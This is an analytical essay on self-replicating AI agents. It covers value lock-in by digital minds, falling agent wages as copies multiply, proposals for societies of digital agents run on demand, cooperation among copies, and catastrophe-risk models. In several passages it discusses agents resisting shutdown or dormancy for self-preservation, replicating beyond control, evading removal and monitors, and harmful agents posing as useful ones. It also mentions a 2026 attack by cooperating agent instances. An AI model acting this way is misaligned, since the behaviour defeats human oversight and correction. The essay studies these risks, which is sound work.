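This reply is plausible as long as fraud remains harder than honest work. People usually know whom they are trading with and can take a cheat to court, whereas an agent that has already made fifty copies loses little when one is caught. Another commenter adds that harmful agents would benefit from looking like useful ones. The essay compares the likely damage to that of computer viruses, which cost a lot of money but do not threaten civilisation, and predicts that the danger will grow as models improve.

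Variation makes the agents harder to wipe out, because those that survive a partial removal pass on the traits that let them escape. The rest of the civilisation benefits less from this variation, because agents with different instructions still share every defect of the language model they all use.

### How digital minds could lock in their values

An institution could also use copying to prevent errors and drift. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would make extreme lock-in technically possible.

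One argument for lock-in is that a digital mind is a file, so anyone who can build a mind with certain values can also store it. Human minds hold complicated values, which suggests that digital minds could too. Error correction and distant backups can keep the file intact for as long as the machines run.

The stored mind must also keep acting on its values. If the values occupy a separate part of the file, that part can stay fixed while the rest learns. If they are spread over many habits and intuitions, as they seem to be in people, experience may change them. To limit this drift, the institution could regularly restart its agents from the stored version, give most of them narrow jobs, and give none of them tasks that resemble moral philosophy.

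Human regimes often change when a leader dies or when officials rebel. An institution run by digital minds could avoid both, because its leader would have backups and its officials could be copies of a trusted mind. The remaining threat would be outside force, which the institution could resist if the strongest economic and military powers had founded it together. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could pursue its founding values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and mostly leave aside whether it is likely or desirable.

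The experiments of 2026 suggest that retraining would be a poor way to pass on values, since even a simple liking for owls faded within ten generations. Storing the original file avoids that loss. The experiments also suggest that the institution would have to limit what its agents say to one another between restarts, or use agents that hold their views in discussion as firmly as GPT-4.1 did.

Beliefs might also become fixed without anyone planning it. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and later learn from what those users write. In records of conversations with GPT models, they found that diversity fell suddenly after new versions came out and stayed lower. This fits their hypothesis, although a change in who was using the service could have had a similar effect. Such a loop would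 be much weaker than a deliberate lock-in, because people could still stop using the models or train them differently.

### Whether stability protects a civilisation

Very long-term protection needs somebody to maintain it. Sandberg and Armstrong's schedule for lasting indefinitely requires very few copies, but a government that loses interest after eight centuries will not make the next one. An institution with stable values could keep refuges supplied and enforce a ban on a dangerous weapon long after everyone had forgotten the war that led to it. Stability may also help in a conflict. *AGI and lock-in* suggests that random errors would split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer.

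The same institution would preserve its founders' mistakes. Suppose there is a probability w that the founding values contain a grave error. Under perfect lock-in, that error is permanent. In an open civilisation, let c be the chance per century of correcting a grave error that exists, and d the chance of making one when there is none. In the long run such a civilisation is in error for a fraction of the time equal to

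d/(c + d)

Suppose a civilisation that locks in its values has a 20 per cent chance of locking in the wrong ones. An open civilisation that corrects 30 per cent of its errors per century, and has a 5 per cent chance per century of drifting from right values to wrong ones, is in error about 14 per cent of the time in the long run, so it does better than the locked one. If it corrects only 10 per cent of its errors per century, it is in error a third of the time and does worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but people who expect future generations to be better informed should be reluctant to fix values now.

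The formula treats every error as correctable, but a nuclear war might not be. This strengthens the case for fixing a few protective rules and leaving other questions open. But even a protective rule can become harmful. If each year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a change that makes a fixed rule unsafe, the rule has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of remaining safe for 100,000 years.

Fixed values do not guarantee correct decisions either. A commenter in the same discussion imagines a civilisation that aims to produce as much happiness as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but all the civilisation's agents share the reasoning flaw that makes it convincing, so they convert everything to the new design while their official goal stays the same.

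The civilisation could forbid reasoning that might lead to such conclusions. This would stop progress in philosophy and perhaps much technical progress, because using a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. A commenter in the discussion proposes instead that the civilisation repeat its reasoning under many different conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. That would help if the reviewers differed enough, but a million copies of one mind would probably all approve the same bad argument.

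### Shocks and rivals

Backups and error correction protect an institution against small accidents, but a disaster that destroyed power stations and chip factories everywhere would stop its agents and might end the lock-in too. Stable values could make such a disaster less likely.

Rivals could also break a lock-in. Storing everything 25 times would reduce a civilisation's usable storage to 4 per cent of the total, and a competitor that kept fewer copies could use more of its own. However, an institution would need this much protection for only a few crucial files, such as the minds of its decision-makers, and the extra copies would take up little storage. An institution with no rivals might still choose less protection, accepting some risk of drift for ten times as much usable storage.

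According to the defence of the argument in the discussion, competition among several powers could prevent lock-in, but it might fail to do so in two ways. The powers could agree on a compromise and build a stable institution to enforce it. Alternatively, defence could be so much easier than attack that each power made itself stable and none could dislodge the others.

Lock-in also requires builders to be able to give agents the values the builders intend. If they get the values wrong and notice too late, the backups and restarts will protect the wrong values just as well. A civilisation with several stable powers would be unlikely to have the same mistake everywhere, unless those powers had all built their institutions from copies of one model.

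## Competition for resources, and running agents only on demand

All agents need electricity, chips and somewhere to run, whether one power controls them or several do. If nothing stops them from copying themselves, they will fill the available machines, and each agent will earn less as their number grows.

### Why income falls as agents multiply

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that when population can grow faster than output, wages fall until people can barely live on them. Econlib, an economics website, calls this model a "colossal failure" for human populations in recent centuries, but predicts that it will hold once people can copy minds like software. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, had already predicted that emulated minds would reproduce quickly and wages would fall, although total wealth would rise.

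Hanson, an economist, later told Gizmodo that an emulation's wage would have to cover the rent and running cost of its hardware, a share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to make a second productive emulation compete for the job. If an emulated accountant costs a million dollars to train and then has a million copies, training adds only one dollar to the cost of each.

Machines may raise human wages at first. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which computers start with the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, which makes people more productive in the rest. Wages can fall later, when computers do most jobs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives a general reason for such a fall, which is that each additional worker adds less if production needs something scarce that investment cannot quickly supply.

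To see how this works, suppose that N agents share a fixed supply R of energy and materials, and that output is A√(NR), where A is a constant. If agents earn what one more of them would add to output, the wage is

w = (A/2)√(R/N)

Four times as many agents produce twice as much in total, but each earns half as much. If an agent at first earns 32 times its running cost, then after ten doublings in their number its wage will only just cover that cost, and further copies will lose money. Total output will have risen 32-fold, but people who compete with agents for work will earn no more than an agent's running cost.

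Hanson also expects an economy of emulations to double about once a month. Econlib (2016) objects that he lacks the extraordinary evidence this claim requires. But the forecast of low wages does not depend on that growth rate. If agents can double daily, they will outgrow the energy supply whether it doubles in a month or in fifty years.

### No margin for a bad year

When wages only just cover running costs, a small shock makes agents unprofitable. In the model, losing 20 per cent of the energy and materials cuts the wage by about 11 per cent, so every agent costs more than it earns. Operators can suspend a fifth of the agents until supplies recover, whereas people on the same wages would still need to eat during the shortage.

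If the agents stop copying themselves two doublings earlier, each earns twice its running cost, and the supply of energy and materials could fall by 75 per cent before the wage failed to cover that cost. Output is only half as large, but there are a quarter as many agents to run, so the surplus after running costs is only 25 per cent smaller. A civilisation could therefore gain a large safety margin for a fairly small loss of surplus.

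Competition makes it hard to keep such a margin or to pay for other precautions. An agent that earns 1 per cent more than it costs to run cannot afford a safety check that adds 2 per cent to that cost. Shulman notes that competitive pressure could force everyone to adopt a change to emulations that raised productivity, even if it also raised the risk of insanity or altered values.

Welfare payments alone would not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapidly reproducing digital minds could exhaust a universal basic income. A trillion dollars a year divided among 50 million people gives each of them 20,000 dollars. If five billion digital minds also have an equal claim, everyone gets less than 200 dollars a year, which is too little to feed a person, though it might keep a program running.

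Shulman and Bostrom ask what humans would do if anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably make parents post a bond large enough to support each child, or ration births by permit. They think similar limits might be acceptable for digital minds. They also suggest that humans could do very well with a tiny share of a much richer world. If digital minds had 99.99 per cent of all resources, the remaining 0.01 per cent might give humans over 90 per cent of what they would want from having everything.

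### The case against exponential replication

In *Life revolution scenario* (2023), Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that exponential self-replication is itself dangerous. They criticise the way existing living things, including humans, reproduce, but they favour digital life and propose that humans gradually hand control of technology to a society of digital agents. One sentence in their abstract seems to describe this society as also based on exponential self-replication, but the body of the paper makes clear that the society would abandon it.

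They assume that the common goal of all life is the survival of information, such as genes and knowledge. A population of independent individuals that can reproduce serves this goal well, because the survivors can replace what a disaster destroys. They agree with the optimists on this point, but they object to populations of nearly identical individuals that multiply without limit while each looks after itself.

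Such populations are homogeneous. Animals can breed only with others like themselves, so offspring resemble their parents, and Yamakawa and Matsuo think that groups of similar individuals are less creative. Animals and people also tend to favour those who resemble them, which divides one group from another.

Biological species are wasteful because they preserve their genes only by keeping many bodies alive, and nobody can restart a dead one. Intelligent individuals therefore try to stay alive even when the species does not need them, and the species keeps multiplying as long as it has resources.

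Brains are too small and slow to work out what would be best for everyone, so each individual pursues its own interests and comes into conflict with others. Unreliable communication makes others' intentions hard to judge, which leads to suspicion and then aggression. Populations that grow exponentially in a finite world end up taking resources from each other by force.

Yamakawa and Matsuo argue that technology has in effect made the world smaller, so that a conflict fought with nuclear weapons or engineered viruses could threaten all life, unlike a fight between two tribes with spears. As technology becomes cheaper, more individuals can cause such a disaster. Humans are also poorly suited to govern these technologies because they cannot redesign their brains to keep up.

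Yamakawa and Matsuo trace these problems to seven limits of biological life, and match each with something that digital agents could do:

| Limit of biological life | Digital alternative |
|---|---|
| Offspring must grow brains like their parents' | Build hardware to any design |
| Evolution tests only small variations, in real life | Search widely for designs in simulation |
| Different species do not share designs | Share designs throughout society |
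| Unreliable communication causes suspicion | Exchange data reliably, or even share memory |
| Brains have little computing power | Use fast, large computers |
| Nobody can restart a dead individual | Suspend agents and restart them later |
| Genes last only if living things keep copying them | Store data cheaply |

The digital society would keep agent designs in storage and run agents only when needed. If a bridge collapsed, for example, the society would start agents suited to rebuilding it and suspend them when they had finished. Some agents would always run, to manage the society's goals, look after the stored designs, and continue scientific and technical work.

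A "distributed goal management system" would coordinate the agents. When an agent starts, it works out its own goals as steps towards one common goal. Agents share these goals, settle conflicts between them and monitor one another. An agent convinced that all the others have acceptable goals does not need to prepare for an attack.

Yamakawa's shorter 2024 version, *Sustainability of Digital Life Form Societies*, notes that the original was withdrawn from a journal. It is more cautious than the original and warns that a digital society is not guaranteed to avoid extinction, and that exponentially replicating digital agents could themselves fight a war that devastates the world. It also puts more emphasis on how a digital society could support humans.

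### What on-demand running achieves

A dormant agent uses almost no electricity and cannot make mistakes. When one faulty agent could cause a catastrophe, running a twentieth as many agents cuts the risk to about a twentieth, as long as the risk is small. Running fewer agents only slightly reduces protection against losing a design, because a slowly growing set of backups is enough to preserve it.

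Running agents only on demand need not slow the response to an emergency much either. If 5 per cent of the agents are running and each can start another every ten minutes, all of them will be running within 50 minutes, provided that the idle machines still have power.

But running agents only on demand does not by itself leave any machines idle. According to *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about an economy of emulations, most emulations would be temporary copies deleted after a short task, yet wages would still be close to subsistence. If a million machines each run one-hour jobs without a break, every copy is running on demand, but no machine is ever free. Somebody has to turn down profitable work to keep machines in reserve.

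### From a diagram to a society

Yamakawa and Matsuo support their argument with a diagram of 17 problems and their solutions, drawn using a method from the study of accidents, but they do not measure how well any of the solutions works. They also hold that whoever controls technology must overcome all seven basic limits. If each remedy independently had a 90 per cent chance of working, there would be only a 48 per cent chance that all seven worked.

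The diagram also presents things digital agents could do as things they would do. Their designs could vary widely, but copying an existing design takes fewer resources than creating a new one, and even language models from different companies make similar mistakes. Better communication does not guarantee trust, because a reliable connection also transmits lies accurately.

They warn that intelligent agents with almost any goal tend to seek survival and resources to achieve it, so advanced AI would probably drift away from the goals humans gave it. The same tendency could turn agents away from the society's common goal. Making survival of information the common goal helps only partly, since an agent may care more about its own survival. Such an agent would have a reason to refuse if the society asked it to stay dormant for a thousand years so that others could use the electricity.

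Yamakawa and Matsuo reply that suspension is not death, because others can restart the agent. They also think that agents society has started for a purpose do not need to compete for approval. Both replies depend on agents trusting whoever controls restarts.

Yamakawa and Matsuo admit that they have not identified the technology a digital society would need to sustain itself. With current methods, a machine that could fully reproduce itself would have to be as large as a chip factory. They have only one rough proposal for getting there, and they expect people to be uncomfortable with a final stage in which only human-like patterns survive. Digital agents would speak for humanity in that society, but it is unclear whether those agents would be ready in time or how long they would remain useful to the rest of it. A society that preserved all of humanity's knowledge after the last human died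 could still meet Yamakawa and Matsuo's standard of success, but it would fail the test of feeding people through a disaster.

### Agents that do not hold back

Yamakawa and Matsuo concede that among living things "thriftier groups will be overwhelmed by greedy rivals". Selection could favour greedy lineages of digital agents in the same way. In the earlier model, when a society runs a quarter of the agents it could support, each agent earns twice its running cost, so anyone who adds a copy makes a profit. If a lineage with 1 per cent of the running agents doubles daily while the others hold back, it will use up the whole reserve within nine days and make up about three quarters of the population.

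Their answer is that agents would monitor each other's goals. The monitors would have to cover every agent that could obtain a machine, and act within days. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that controlling this kind of evolution would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. A less ambitious method is for machine owners to refuse to run unauthorised copies, which they can do without knowing the copies' goals, but this fails if even a few large owners make exceptions.

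A shared goal-management system could also be a common cause of failure. Suppose the shared goal includes saving electricity but omits protecting vaccines. Agents everywhere might then switch off vaccine refrigerators, and their monitors would approve. Yamakawa and Matsuo would spread the system across many agents to make it robust. That protects it against losing some machines, but not against an error in the goal or in reasoning that all the agents share.

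Running agents only on demand adds another weak point, because a fault in the programs that start them could leave the whole reserve inactive. A second starting system of a different design would reduce this risk, as would having people who know how to start the most important agents by hand.

### Copies that cooperate

Shulman thinks copies of one emulation could avoid much of the conflict that Yamakawa and Matsuo expect. He describes a "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Its members start from a saved state that testers have examined for loyalty, and agree to be deleted before their values can change. The group can also save a member in its most productive state and start a fresh copy from it for each short task, which is another form of on-demand running.

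A superorganism can limit its own numbers without a law requiring it to, because its members share the profit. In the earlier model, a lineage with no rivals earns the most by stopping at a quarter of the population that competition would produce, where each copy earns twice its running cost. The lineage therefore has a selfish reason to keep the same reserve that made the civilisation more robust.

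Rivals weaken that reason. Suppose k equal lineages supply the same kind of work, and each runs the most profitable number of copies given how many the others run. The wage is then 2k/(2k − 1) times the running cost.

| Competing lineages | Wage as a multiple of running cost | Share of energy and materials that could be lost before wages fell below running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 44% |
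| 10 | 1.05 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1% |

Cooperation between copies thus removes competition within a lineage but not between lineages, and it could make war between lineages more likely. Shulman imagines a power that could destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population in retaliation. Individuals who wanted to live would dread this outcome. A superorganism might accept it because it could replace its dead members with copies run on new hardware built with the spoils of war, though any humans living among them could not be replaced this way.

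Shulman also describes how rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty. Joint teams with copies from every lineage would inspect each territory. The teams would run inside a program that all sides could check for tampering. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only in short public messages, so that none could secretly send military information home. Regularly restoring the teams to a saved state would erase what they had learned. On a larger scale, such agreements could unite the lineages under one global authority and end the competition. Shulman accepts that this authority could also become a permanent tyranny.

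Hanson doubts that cooperation would extend so far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that people and animals share values closely in small groups but much less in large ones. Keeping values the same is hard when members adapt to different jobs. If a superorganism allows only short-lived copies of one central mind, it may have no easy way to combine what they learn, so it will innovate less. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade could achieve most of the same gains. An emulation could even agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running.

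He therefore expects organisations somewhat larger than today's, but none that spans a civilisation. If he is right, many lineages will compete and the safety margin will be small. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face slightly supports Shulman's view, since most of the agents involved were instances of one model and cooperated readily, though their training may explain the cooperation. The attack provides no evidence about how rival lineages would treat each other.

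### Whether replication dooms every technological species

*The Pandora Filter* (2026), a preprint that has not been through peer review, makes a broader claim about self-replicating species. It argues that climate change, the loss of biodiversity and technological dangers have arisen together because such species keep expanding as they approach the limits of their planet. If rᵢ is the chance that action i has catastrophic side effects, the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is

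∏(1 − rᵢ)

In the preprint, a species passes the planetary threshold when its actions can affect the whole planet, and reaches the "Pandora Point" when its cumulative risk of severe or extinction-level harm exceeds 0.5. The preprint argues that the time between the two is short compared with the life of a civilisation.

The formula does not establish this, because the result depends on how the risks change over time. If the risk stays at 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk passes 50 per cent after 69 years. If it starts at 1 per cent and falls by a hundredth of its value each year, that takes 117 years. If it falls by a fiftieth each year, the cumulative risk never exceeds 40 per cent, and the species never reaches the Pandora Point.

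The threshold of 0.5 is also arbitrary. With a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, raising the threshold to 0.9 would extend the time to reach it from 69 years to 229. Multiplying the separate probabilities assumes that the risks are independent, which overstates the total risk if they tend to occur together. The formula also does not include replication. Replication matters only if a growing population takes more risks or larger ones, and a species that did not replicate would get the same result if it took the same risks.

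*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) uses a similar model for self-replicating weapons, such as microbes, that an individual could own. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, half of all civilisations would be gone after about 700 years and only one in 10²⁴ would remain after 56,000 years. This assumes that the total risk stays at 0.1 per cent a year and that defences never improve. If each person were ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe, half would last 7,000 years. If the million were instead digital agents, and every new copy could obtain such a weapon, ten doublings would cut the 700 years to about eight months.
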